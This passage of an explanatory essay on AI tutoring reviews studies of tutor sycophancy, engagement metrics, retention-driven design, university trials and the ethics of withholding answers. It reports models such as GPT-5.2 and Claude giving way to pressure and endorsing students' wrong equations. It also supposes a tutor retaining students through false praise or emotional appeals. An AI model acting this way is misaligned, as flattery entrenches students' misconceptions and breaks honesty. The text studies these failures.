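Both models failed about 14% of the time overall, but a single score for each would have hidden that they failed in different situations. GPT-5.2 gave way most often when the student was distressed, and Claude when the student changed the context. Claude gave way to a change of context most often when the student had started hesitantly (27% of the time), and did so 26% of the time in maths.

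The test never has the student ask again without applying pressure, so some failures may occur because the model never understood the misconception. Ignorance can't explain all of them, though. The misconceptions were the same under every kind of pressure, yet GPT-5.2 failed more than twice as often when the student appealed for sympathy as when she changed the context.

Deciding what counts as a failure was also difficult. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged every reply. They disagreed about 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's, mostly because Claude classed a reply as a failure and GPT-5.2 classed it as a tactful correction. GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own replies, but it also missed most of the failures in Claude's, so it was probably lenient in general and not only towards itself.

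Kasneci and Kasneci settled all 530 disagreements themselves and judged 520 of them to be failures. They used their own definition of failure, and outside teachers might have accepted more of the replies. But they also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and found ten more failures. If the other passed replies failed at the same rate, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, although a sample of 98 makes this a rough estimate.

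The disagreement matters for training as well as testing. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest change to a reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the example with two replies, that change subtracts 0.41 from the reward whenever the tutor praises the wrong equation. To apply it, the developer needs a way to detect the praise. If GPT-5.2 had checked its own replies, it would have flagged none of them. Outright agreement with w + (w + 3) = 40 is fairly easy to detect if the developer supplies the solution, but a reply that says the equation "makes sense in its own way" is harder to catch.

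### Whether giving way is always a failure

Kasneci and Kasneci consider three objections to treating these failures as a safety problem: that agreeing too readily is a quality problem that better instructions or product design could fix, that existing tests of factual accuracy are enough, and that calling the problem a safety risk stretches the term. They reply that an answer can be harmless in the usual sense and still strengthen a false belief, because students trust a tutor and rarely check what it tells them.

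The disagreement is partly about whether to call sycophancy a safety risk. Either way, a school that follows the English standards has to avoid products that flatter. The claim that accuracy tests are enough is weaker, since a model can answer correctly and then change its answer when a student objects. But Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that they haven't shown that these failures leave students with lasting misconceptions, and the case for calling sycophancy a safety risk depends on such evidence.

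Another objection is that a tutor should often defer to the teacher. Teachers choose notation, simplify topics and set conventions, and a student who ignores them may lose marks. Kasneci and Kasneci accept this, and count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor should correct at that level. If the student's notes call the width x and the tutor has been calling it w, the tutor should switch to x. If her notes seem to say that adding the two sides gives the area, the tutor shouldn't agree, but it can suggest that the notes may describe half the perimeter and that she should ask her teacher.

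The remaining objection is that firm correction can discourage students, so a softer reply may be a reasonable compromise between accuracy and feelings. Kasneci and Kasneci agree that tutors should be tactful, and don't count warmth or caution as failures. But this works only if a tutor can comfort a student while still correcting the mistake. GPT-5.2 failed in 18% of cases involving appeals for sympathy, which suggests that this is hard for a model to do consistently.

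They also wrote an instruction telling a tutor to be kind and supportive without validating incorrect claims, but don't make clear whether the models had it during the reported tests. The easiest remedy may therefore have already failed, or it may not have been tried. Comparing the same dialogues with and without the instruction would show whether it works.

### Warmth without flattery

Research on feedback gives some support to the worry about discouragement. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined many earlier experiments and found that feedback usually improved performance but sometimes lowered it. They proposed that feedback works best when it directs people's attention to the task and how to do it better, and less well when it directs their attention to themselves, which praise can do as easily as criticism.

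This theory doesn't support hiding a mistake. "You're a natural at algebra" draws the fifteen-year-old's attention to her ability, and would even if her equation were right. "You always get these wrong" does the same more cruelly. "You've written the length correctly as w + 3" is also praise, but it is true and shows her which part of her work to keep. The tutor can then point out that 40 is an area and ask how she would get an area from two sides.

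Cheng and colleagues give a reason to think that warmth and agreement have separate effects. In one of their experiments, with 804 people, they varied whether the replies took the person's side and whether the tone was informal and emotionally warm or neutral and machine-like. Taking the person's side affected how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends, how they rated the quality of the replies and whether they wanted to return. Tone had no significant effect on any of these.

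If this holds for tutoring, making a tutor sound colder won't stop it from flattering, and a friendly tone won't by itself mislead anyone. A tutor that lost ratings by correcting students also wouldn't fully regain them by using a nicer tone. But the experiment's participants were adults reading about an imaginary conflict. A kind tone may determine whether a tired teenager who is close to giving up tries the next step.

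A developer could test how tone affects students by giving two groups the same corrections, one in a warm tone and the other in a neutral tone, and comparing how many students continue and how well they do on a later problem without help. A third group could get warm replies that leave mistakes uncorrected, but only if the experiment is short and the mistakes are corrected before the students leave.

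When the fifteen-year-old asks the tutor not to tell her she is wrong again, the tutor can point out her mistake without using that word. It can say that many people mix up area and perimeter and that she labelled the two sides correctly, then ask her to work out the area of a garden 18.5 metres by 21.5 metres.

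## Engagement: time, return and mental effort

Behavioural engagement is what logs record, such as minutes, sessions, messages and return visits. Cognitive engagement is the mental effort a student puts into the material, which logs don't show directly. The fifteen-year-old might spend four minutes with the tutor multiplying 18.5 by 21.5, seeing that the answer is nearly 400 and looking for her mistake. The server may also record four minutes if she messages a friend while the tutor is open in another tab.

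### What the student does with the material

In 2014, the learning scientists Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie described a scale of cognitive engagement called ICAP, named after its four levels: interactive, constructive, active and passive. They judge a student's level by what she visibly does with the material. The table applies each level to the garden problem, starting from the lowest.

| Level | What the student does | Example |
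|---|---|---|
| Passive | Takes in information and does nothing else with it | Reads the worked solution |
| Active | Handles the material without adding to it | Copies out the solution |
| Constructive | Produces something the material didn't contain | Explains in her own words why adding two sides can't give an area |
| Interactive | Builds on a partner's ideas while the partner builds on hers | Defends her equation, hears an objection and proposes a better one |

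Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more at each higher level of engagement. The scale is only a rough guide, because a student who reads in silence may be explaining every line to herself. Beginners can also learn a lot from reading a good worked example.

Few conversations with a chatbot are interactive in Chi and Wylie's sense, though all are in the everyday sense. A student who pastes in a problem and reads the solution is passive. Typing "idk" five times would add five messages to the log without improving her understanding of area.

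Activity can fall even when students work more carefully. In the Tennessee fractions experiment, students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately than those without it, according to *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. A product team that counted completed questions would have concluded that the AI made practice worse.

### Software that students don't open

The best reason for developers to care about engagement is that students can't learn from a program they don't use. KIRO 7's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* reports that well-designed tutoring software built before chatbots helped students learn significantly more in rigorous studies, but that many students didn't want to use it.

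Education researchers call a related pattern the five-percent problem. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that only about 5% of students use a typical education product as directed. The others don't log in at home, or sit idly through the screen time their school has scheduled. If, hypothetically, the 5% gained 0.3 standard deviations and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.015. A company that reports results only for students who used its product as directed could truthfully advertise a large gain even if the school's average barely changed.

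Chatbots haven't solved this problem. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, describes two randomised trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. According to the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Study*, the trials followed about 350 children, who were supposed to log on for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some were assigned to work alone, and others had an adult with them to keep them engaged rather than to teach. Nearly half of those assigned to work alone never used the platform, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

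*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that in evaluations so far, human oversight has improved engagement with AI tutors but not achievement. Children have to log on to learn from an AI tutor, but what they do there also has to teach them something.

Students can also use a practice site and gain nothing from the AI tutor inside it. *One Click Away* describes a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. During daily remedial maths sessions, students used Khan Academy, a practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo set to coach them without giving answers. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that Khanmigo produced no improvement in maths over Khan Academy practice alone. If this was because students didn't want the questions, as her title suggests, better questions wouldn't have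 helped unless students were willing to answer them.

A worse tutor can teach more than a better one if students use it for longer. In a hypothetical example, a student learns one unit an hour from a tutor and uses it for 60 minutes a week, so she learns one unit a week. A better tutor teaches her two units an hour, but she stops after 20 minutes a week, so she learns only two-thirds of a unit. She would need to use the better tutor for 30 minutes a week to learn as much.

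This calculation assumes that a student learns as much in the last minute of a session as in the first. If a developer stretches the better tutor's sessions from 20 minutes to 60 by adding animations and repeating easy questions, the student may still learn only two-thirds of a unit, even though her logged engagement would triple.

### When impulses and considered wishes differ

Companies often infer what people want from their behavior. In a 2022 paper on media platforms, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed how this inference can be wrong even when a company only wants to make its users better off.

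In their model, each item on a platform has a value to the user on reflection, and it may also appeal to her impulses. If the next item appeals to her impulses, she carries on without really deciding to. If it doesn't, she considers whether staying is worth her time, knowing that her impulses may take over again. The company sees how long she stays but not whether she stayed on impulse or after reflection.

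A simplified version with invented numbers shows the result. A student opens a vocabulary app before bed. On reflection, she values the first exercise at 3 points and each further one at minus half a point, because she would rather be asleep. After every exercise, there is some chance that a badge or a sound prompts her to do another, and otherwise she stops.

| Chance of being carried on | Average number of exercises | Value to her on reflection |
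|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −1.5 |

As the badges become harder to resist, her use rises from two exercises to ten and she benefits less and less. At 90%, she would be better off without the app, and she may delete it if she realises this. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where a series of changes can keep raising use until people abruptly quit.

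People also stay longer when a product becomes more valuable to them. If the app's exercises taught this student more, she might do five because she wanted to. So whether more use is good for her depends on how the developer obtained it, and an experiment that counts only exercises can't tell whether she did more because they were valuable to her or because the app appealed to her impulses. A company that keeps whichever version gets the most use will appeal to her impulses whenever that is the easier way to hold her attention.

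The model describes media that people find hard to put down, which is rarely true of algebra homework. At eleven at night, the fifteen-year-old's impulse is to close the tutor, while her considered wish is to pass the test. A feature that keeps her working for another ten minutes could therefore serve that wish, as the Study Hours she set on Sunday do, but only if those ten minutes help with the test and passing still matters more to her than ten minutes' sleep.

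### Streaks, reminders and game rewards

Language-learning apps often show a streak, the number of days in a row someone has completed a lesson. Daily practice is worth encouraging because people remember more when they spread their practice over several days. A streak can motivate a learner to practise on a day when she doesn't feel like it.

A streak usually counts an easy lesson the same as a difficult one. A learner who remembers her 200-day streak ten minutes before midnight therefore has a strong incentive to repeat the easiest lesson in the app. She keeps the streak by tapping on words she has known for months, but learns almost nothing. Points and league tables create a similar incentive if easy exercises are the fastest way to earn points.

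Streaks can also discourage people. In experiments published in 2023, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found that people were less likely to continue an activity when a record of their behaviour highlighted a broken streak than when it highlighted an intact one. Counting only the learners still on a streak would miss the ones who gave up after breaking theirs.

In 2020, the language-learning company Duolingo published research by Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles on an algorithm that chooses which reminder to send each learner. A reminder counted as successful if the learner completed a lesson within two hours. Compared with the company's existing method, the algorithm raised the number of people using the app each day by 0.5% and the share of new users who stayed by 2%. These gains are useful to a company with many millions of users, but the headline results measure whether people return,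 not what they learn.

Experiments on teaching methods can use the same measure. Settles and Brendan Meeder had earlier developed a model of how quickly Duolingo's learners forget words, which the app could use to decide what they should review. They reported in 2016 that one version of the model increased daily engagement by 12%. If learners came back because the reviews suited them better, even a critic should welcome the increase. But the figure alone doesn't show that the teaching improved, because a change unrelated to teaching, such as a bigger cartoon trophy, might have increased engagement by the same amount.

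It is hard for a school to judge a streak by the English standard against designs that prolong use, because the company can always reply that it wants children to practise. The school would do better to ask the company what students remember. To find out, the company could remove the streak for a random half of its learners and test everyone's vocabulary two months later, including those who had stopped using the app. It could also count a day towards the streak only if the learner recalls some words she last saw a week ago, which would make the streak harder to keep with little effort.

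### A tutor that predicts whether the learner will stay

A designer can make the tutor itself account for the risk that a student will leave. Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* for a program that chooses which English word a learner should study next. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many sequences of actions and learns which lead to the most reward.

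Its reward for each exercise has two parts. The first is the increase in the learner's chance of recalling the word, which the exercise is assumed to restore to 100%. The second is the increase in the word's half-life, the time it takes for her chance of recalling it to fall to 50%. If a word has a half-life of four days and she last saw it eight days ago, her chance of recalling it is 25%, so reviewing it earns 0.75 plus a weighted amount for the longer half-life.

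The program also has to value future exercises. Designers normally multiply future rewards by a fixed number slightly below one, such as 0.99:

value of an exercise = learning gain now + 0.99 × value of what follows

Zhai and colleagues replaced the fixed number with an estimate of whether this learner will continue after this exercise:

value of an exercise = learning gain now + chance of staying × value of what follows

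Replacing the fixed multiplier of 0.99 with the learner's chance of continuing can reverse the program's choice. In an invented example, an easier word brings a gain of 1 and leaves the learner with a 99% chance of continuing, while a harder word brings a gain of 1.5 and leaves her with a 95% chance. If the program kept giving her the same kind of word, the total value of those words would be the gain divided by one minus the multiplier. Harder words are worth 150 and easier words 100 under the fixed multiplier, but harder words are worth only 30 when the multiplier is her chance of continuing, and easier words are still worth 100.

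Under this formula, the program gets no reward for keeping a learner who learns nothing, because the formula multiplies the chance that the learner stays by how much they learn later. If a developer added minutes to the reward instead, the program would be rewarded for keeping that learner.

The data came from MaiMemo, a vocabulary app with over two million daily users. Zhai and colleagues used more than 23 million records from 33,700 learners for whom the app had chosen words at random. They built a simulator from half of these learners to predict whether a learner will continue and what she will remember, and trained the program on it. They built a second simulator from another 40% of the learners for the final test. In this test, a thousand simulated learners tried to master 1,000 words in 28 days, with 150 exercises a day, and could drop out at any point.

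With the full program, 31.1% of the simulated learners completed the course, compared with 11.2% for the best competing method. All 1,000 took the final exam, including those who had dropped out, and the average score was 55.9% with the full program and 22.4% with the best competing method. Removing the chance of staying hurt results more than removing any other component tested, though even that version beat the competing methods. Zhai and colleagues followed one simulated learner in detail. The version without the chance of staying introduced many new and difficult words early, and the learner quit. The full program started with easier words, raised the difficulty gradually and kept the same learner for all 28 days.

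No real student used any of these programs, and the simulation is biased towards longer sessions. In it, a learner masters a word every time she studies it, so each extra exercise teaches her something even if a real learner would be too tired by then to learn much. The data on what people remembered came from learners telling the app whether they knew a word, and people can overestimate what they know. The second simulator has both problems too, because the researchers built it in the same way with data from the same app, although from different learners.

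Real students have tried a tutor that adjusts difficulty, though for a different purpose. KIRO 7 reports on a study of close to 800 Taiwanese high-school students who learned Python in a five-month online course. All had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers, but half received problems in a fixed order, while an algorithm chose problems for the other half to suit their progress. The second group did better on the final exam. A draft of the paper appeared in March 2026, before peer review. The result supports matching difficulty to students' progress, but not adjusting it based on predictions of whether they'll leave.

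A chatbot tutor that took into account the chance of a student staying would also have more ways to raise it than MaiMemo's program, which can only choose which words a student studies. The chatbot might keep a student from leaving by praising a wrong equation, giving away an answer or telling her that it will miss her. Zhai and colleagues' formula would discourage this only if the developer measured the student's learning well enough to notice that she had stopped learning.

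### An AI assistant at the University of Maryland

The figures above measure how much students use the tutor. An AI tutor might replace some of their other engagement with the course, such as posting in discussions, taking quizzes and visiting their instructor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested for this effect with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to their course website. Barshay reports that 15 instructors did. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, had asked for the trial before deciding whether to offer the assistant to all 40,000 students.

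The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected. Instructors could choose a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default the assistant explained things directly.

When Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant. Recorded participation on the course site, which includes discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also reports fewer page views and active days. Across all courses, the estimated fall in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Students who were the first in their family to attend university had estimated losses more than twice those of other students.

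Some of the drop in page views may be harmless, since a student who asks the assistant for an exam date doesn't need to look it up on the course site. The drop in quizzes and discussion posts is more worrying, because both are part of how students learn. People who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they asked their instructors fewer questions about the course, though students who turn to a chatbot may have been less inclined to ask anyway.

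But few students used the assistant. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that 14.63% of students with access tried it at least once, and about 40% of those had only one session. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that a tool used so little should have almost no average effect, and that the trial's large negative effects aren't believable on their face. He praises the trial's ambition but calls many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong.

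Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Playtech reports a grade difference of 4.12 points out of 100 between sections of the same course. If the assistant harmed only the people who used it, and about 15% of students in those sections used it too, users must have lost about 28 points on average. Their participation would also have had to fall by about six standard deviations. Neither figure is plausible, because most users opened the assistant no more than a few times.

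If the effects are real, they must therefore have reached students who never used the assistant. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), Rice suggests that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable in general, so students turned to other AI tools. This is possible, and everyone had easy access to ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would need to compare how much students with and without the assistant used other chatbots.

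Alternatively, the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The trial had thousands of students but assigned only 30 instructors, and one strict marker can lower the grades of a whole section. If 10% of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors (an assumed figure), and each taught about 79 students, the trial would be about as informative as one that assigned 270 students individually. Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of these differences but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

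Instructors also decide how much there is to do on a course site. Playtech reports no significant difference in the share of assignments students handed in or in whether they met deadlines. If the instructors with the assistant set fewer online activities, recorded participation could fall sharply while students still handed in the usual share of their work. Instructors might have set fewer by chance, or because an instructor expected the assistant to provide some of the practice. Counting the quizzes and discussions in each section would show whether they set fewer.

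The trial is therefore weak evidence that the assistant lowered grades, but better evidence of how students behave when a university adds a chatbot to a course and lets them use it as they choose. Of their 3,460 requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11.3% involved practice or preparing for a test. Only 0.7%, about two dozen, were for feedback on the student's own work, which the fifteen-year-old could have requested when she pasted in her equation. Bartanen also points out that only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term, so the trial tested a question-answering service more than a tutor.

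### Time taken from the rest of the course

Even if the Maryland estimates are wrong, a developer should count what time with the tutor displaces. In the earlier arithmetic, the student learned more from 60 minutes with the weaker tutor than from 20 minutes with the better one. Suppose that she has only one hour a week for maths outside class, and that her teacher's exercises also teach her one unit an hour. The weaker tutor takes the whole hour, and she learns one unit. The better tutor leaves her 40 minutes, and if she spends them on the exercises rather than on her phone, she learns one and a third units in total.

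AI tutors don't always displace other study. In the German experiment, Fischer and colleagues report that access to the AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations with no loss of reading effort. Students who could use it throughout did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first, so setting aside reading time didn't help. However, these students were preparing for a single exam with the material in front of them, so they had no term of discussions and office hours to neglect.

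CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two classes of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with the same lectures, assignments and exams. Only one class was allowed to use tools such as ChatGPT, and its students received guidance and had to disclose how they used them. Students in the AI class participated more and were more satisfied, but their grades were no better. With only two classes, the difference could be due to a livelier group of students. If AI did cause it, the result is a modest success for engagement, since students enjoyed the course more and learned no less.

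Displacement is also less likely when the teacher decides what students do with the tutor. Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. In the 2025–26 school year, schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered it to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems, so work with the tutor was part of the course.

Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised year-end maths test than similar students who used it less or not at all. This is a correlation, because students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins more. Those who did might have been more motivated and scored higher anyway. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction, because the schools encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students. Accelerate, the non-profit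 organisation that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

Half the students reached two problems a week on Goblins, which is only a little over 50 in a school year. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for education software. Goblins therefore avoids the five-percent problem only if the threshold is two problems a week. That threshold would be the right one if a randomised trial showed that two problems a week raise scores, because most students would then not need to spend longer.

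Liu thinks students liked Goblins partly because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The tutor also understood Spanish and six other languages. It appeared to reach some students that software often fails to engage, including English learners and students with disabilities. These features give students a reason to start work their teacher has chosen, unlike a streak, which encourages them to open the app regardless of what they do there.

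Reminders can point students back to the course too. *Let's Chat* (2026) reports an experiment in large undergraduate courses in which a chatbot that didn't use generative AI sent students messages to help them with the course. The messages raised final grades and increased students' use of academic support such as tutoring. On the evening before the fifteen-year-old's test, an AI tutor could similarly remind her that she still mixes up area and perimeter and that her teacher runs a help session before school. It could leave out how many days in a row she has used the app.

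## Student welfare and who may judge it

If the tutor sends the fifteen-year-old to her teacher's help session, she will spend less time with the tutor, and most adults would say this is good for her. She may disagree, because she would have to get up an hour earlier. People can disagree about what is good for her overall, and about who should decide when she and the tutor's makers want different things.

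### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three kinds, a division that Derek Parfit popularised in 1984. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and their lists usually include knowledge, friendship and some independence.

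Suppose a student asks an AI tutor for the solution to an algebra problem at eleven the night before a test. A hedonist would count both her immediate relief at getting the solution and how she will feel during the test. If ten irritating minutes with a guiding question would spare her half an hour of panic, the tutor should ask the question on this view. Praise for a wrong equation is a harder case for hedonists. If she enjoys the praise, never discovers the mistake and never suffers for it, a hedonist has to say that the praise was good for her, which most people find hard to accept.

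Under desire theory, whether the tutor helps the student depends on which of her desires it serves. She wants to finish, to pass the test and to sleep. Many desire theorists go by what she would want if she were calm and well informed. That would favour the guiding question if she is simply wrong about what will help her pass. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this only a partial solution for AI systems, because people's wants also change for reasons other than better information. A student may plan to be an engineer at fifteen and a musician at sixteen without either plan being a mistake. Wants also adapt to circumstances, so a girl who has failed maths for years may stop wanting to understand it.

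On an objective-list theory, understanding algebra and being able to work alone are good for the student even if she never cares about either. This gives the tutor a reason to ask the guiding question. But most lists also include health and friendship, and a list doesn't determine how much algebra would make up for ten minutes of lost sleep.

If she has a test in the morning, all three accounts can support the same reply. They differ more clearly if she has no test and is giving up maths in June. A hedonist or a desire theorist would then probably have the tutor give her the answer and let her enjoy her evening. An objective-list theorist would still see some value in her working it out, though perhaps less than in whatever else she might do with the time.

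### Effort and stress in a Cambridge experiment

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, education researchers at the University of Cambridge, measured how students felt while they worked as well as how much they attempted. *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (Ennion, 2025) describes the design. The researchers gave students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college eight maths questions that were deliberately too hard for them, and let them attempt as many as they liked. They randomly assigned each student a human tutor, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, or the open internet.

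The results appeared in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. News Anyway reports that the AI tutor was Khanmigo Lite and that the internet group used a search engine with its AI features switched off. The human tutor and the AI were both supposed to guide students without giving them the answers. After two 20-minute rounds, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo Lite and 32% of those who searched the web.

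The study included task data from 149 students and 154 valid questionnaires, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师*. The three percentages fit 3 students out of 52, 10 out of 52 and 16 out of 50, which total 154. If those are the real counts, the human tutor and the AI differ by only seven students, which chance could explain, though not easily. Chance could quite easily explain the gap between the AI and web search. Only the gap between the human tutor and web search is clearly too large to be due to chance.

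By the end of the second round, students with the AI reported significantly more effort than students with a human tutor. Those with a human tutor attempted the most questions overall. Their ratings of how difficult they found the work fell by 0.39 points on a five-point scale between rounds, compared with 0.16 for students with the AI and 0.15 for those with web search. The kind of help made no difference to whether students later chose easy or hard follow-up problems.

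The extra effort may have helped students remember the material later, or it may have gone into obstacles that a human tutor would have removed. Ennion and McLellan favour the second explanation. They think the human tutors were better at finding what a student had misunderstood, while the chatbot kept students going without making the maths feel much easier. The difficulty ratings are consistent with this, but none of these measures tested what students had learned.

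A hedonist would choose the human tutor on these figures. But a student at home late at night usually doesn't have one, so for her the useful comparison is between the AI and web search, where the stress figures lean towards the AI. Ennion and McLellan suggest that AI could be a middle option between a teacher and unguided study. They warn that the study was small and covered one session at one college, so another chatbot or teacher might give different results.

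### The argument for withholding an answer

The makers of a tutor that refuses to give the solution could defend it like this:

1. The student came to learn.
2. Giving her the answer now would reduce what she learns.
3. The tutor can tell that this is so.
4. A tutor may put her longer aim ahead of her request.

The tutor may withhold the answer if all four claims are true, but they must all be true of the same student at the same moment. If each of the first three held in 90% of conversations, independently of the others, all three would hold in only about 73%. A tutor that always withheld the answer would then act on a false assumption in more than a quarter of its conversations, even if nobody disputed the fourth claim.

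Not every student comes to an AI tutor to learn. An adult might type in the same quadratic equation because she needs the width of a plot for a planning form due at five o'clock. The tutor should give her the answer, since a guiding question may make her miss the deadline for the sake of a skill she never asked to learn.

A fifteen-year-old who doesn't care about maths is a harder case. She didn't come to learn either, because her school sent her. We could repair the argument by saying that she is *there* to learn, but that is the school's purpose, not hers. The repaired argument may still be sound, since most people accept that adults may make children study things they dislike. But it now depends on the school's authority over her, which a company selling directly to teenagers doesn't have. The tutor may also find an aim that she does share. If she wants to pass with as little work as possible,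 it can tell her which two kinds of problem come up most often, coach her on those and give help more freely on the rest.

Giving an answer doesn't always reduce learning. Beginners can learn more from a worked solution, and some students struggle with a step that has nothing to do with the lesson, which can keep them from the part they need to learn. Suppose a student with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers, understands that area is width times length but can't reliably multiply. If the tutor makes her work out 18.5 × 21.5 herself, she may never reach the point of the question, which is that the answer is far from 40. The tutor should give her the product and ask what it shows. Similarly, a student who finds typing painful shouldn't have to explain each step in a full sentence.

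The claim that an AI tutor can judge a student's welfare is probably the weakest. In the British trial of LearnLM, according to Eedi, 44.3% of the edits human tutors made to its drafts were to manage the pace of the conversation when the model's questions frustrated the student, and another 19.5% were to soften its tone. Ennion also thinks a chatbot is worse than a teacher at noticing confusion, frustration and loss of interest.

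A tutor that can't tell what a student needs can ask her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding the answer gains 4 points for a student who came to learn and loses 6 for one who only needs the result, compared with answering. If the tutor thinks the two are equally likely, withholding loses 1 point on average. It should withhold only if it is more than 60% sure that the student came to learn. But if it first asks "Are you practising for a test, or do you just need the result?" and gets an honest reply, it can withhold only from students who came to learn and gain 2 points on average, minus a little for the annoyance of being asked. Students may lie, so a school that cares about this can fix the answer to that question in advance for homework and let the tutor ask about everything else.

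The fourth claim, as it stands, goes wrong when a student is in distress. Suppose she writes at one in the morning that she has been crying for an hour and can't do the last problem. She came to learn, the answer would reduce what she learns tonight, and the tutor may have good evidence of both. It would still be wrong to respond with a guiding question about the area of a rectangle. Her longer-term aims include being well enough to sit the test, so a tutor that considers only learning doesn't serve them. It could show her the solution, tell her to stop for the night and encourage her to talk to her teacher or a parent. Some students will pretend to be upset to get an answer. If the tutor believes them, they copy one solution, which does less harm than doubting a child who is really in trouble.

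### Paternalism and the replies to it

Paternalism means overriding what a person wants, without her consent, for her own good. A tutor that withholds answers can be accused of paternalism because it treats the student as unable to decide how to spend her evening. The charge is most serious when the student is an adult. Parents and teachers overrule young children all the time, but a fifteen-year-old is old enough for her opinion to carry a good deal of weight.

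A tutor's makers can reply that withholding help isn't the same as interfering. A textbook without answers at the back doesn't override anyone's choices, and a student whose tutor refuses can usually open another assistant. This reply is good for a product that people choose freely, but weaker if the school blocks every other tool, or if the company advertised homework help and the tutor asks questions instead.

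Consent at the start is a stronger defence. If the student sets Study Hours on Sunday, the tutor that holds back on Thursday is carrying out her own plan. But on Thursday she says that she has changed her mind, and it isn't obvious why what she wanted on Sunday should count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that treating a person as a series of selves at different times raises difficult questions about how to weigh those selves, and ignores what makes them one person. In practice, her Sunday plan has a better claim to be followed when she made it rested, knew what it would feel like and can change it next Sunday. If her school or her parents switched the setting on, the defence has to rest on their authority instead of her consent.

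A tutor that is open about withholding a solution avoids the worst version of the complaint. It can say, "I'm going to hold the solution back until you've tried the area, because you have a test tomorrow." The student then knows why the solution is being withheld and can argue. A tutor that falsely says it can't solve the problem, or keeps asking questions without disclosing that it has the answer, denies her that chance. Openness can be a disadvantage for the developer, since a student who knows that the answer isn't coming may leave sooner. It also doesn't mean that the student has consented, because a tutor can overrule her openly.

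Letting a student opt out of coaching does more to respect her judgment, since a student who can get the answer by asking again hasn't been overruled. It is hard to make opting out easy enough that she can actually do it, but slow enough that she doesn't do it every time. The tutor could ask for one attempt, or wait two minutes, before giving the solution on request. A school could also let her leave coaching mode but report it to her teacher, though some students would not feel free to leave if their teacher would be told.

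The last reply appeals to the tutor's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align AI systems with standards suited to each system's social role, rather than with people's preferences as such, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this view, an AI tutor should do what a good tutor does, and a good piano teacher doesn't play the piece for her pupil. Even for a general assistant, they think a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. When a choice is hard, they think a good assistant should respect her autonomy by informing her and staying neutral about which option is best.

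This explains why the same model may be right to answer a student's question as an assistant but hold back as a tutor, since the student has asked for a different kind of help in each case. But the role doesn't settle how much to hold back, because good human tutors disagree about that. The company may also write the role to suit itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention maths homework as a narrow setting where people often know how to weigh one value against another, such as correctness against length. That seems right for those two values, but the student, her teacher and her parents may disagree strongly about how to weigh getting an answer tonight against being able to work independently next year.

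### Evidence on dependence

Independence appears on most objective lists of welfare goods, and a student who wants to pass exams needs it too. Her dependence on a tutor is worrying if using it leaves her less able to manage without it. This differs from relying on a calculator for sums she could do by hand, and from becoming emotionally attached to the tutor.

Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* describes a study by David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Wu Yanhui of 27,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom said they used AI models. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But in exams, they scored 20% below the pupils who didn't use AI. The loss was concentrated among those who rushed their homework. Users who spent as long on assignments as non-users lost little.

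These pupils chose whether to use AI and how fast to work. A pupil who has lost interest in school may rush her homework and do badly in exams with or without a chatbot, so the 20% probably reflects other differences between pupils as well as the effect of AI.

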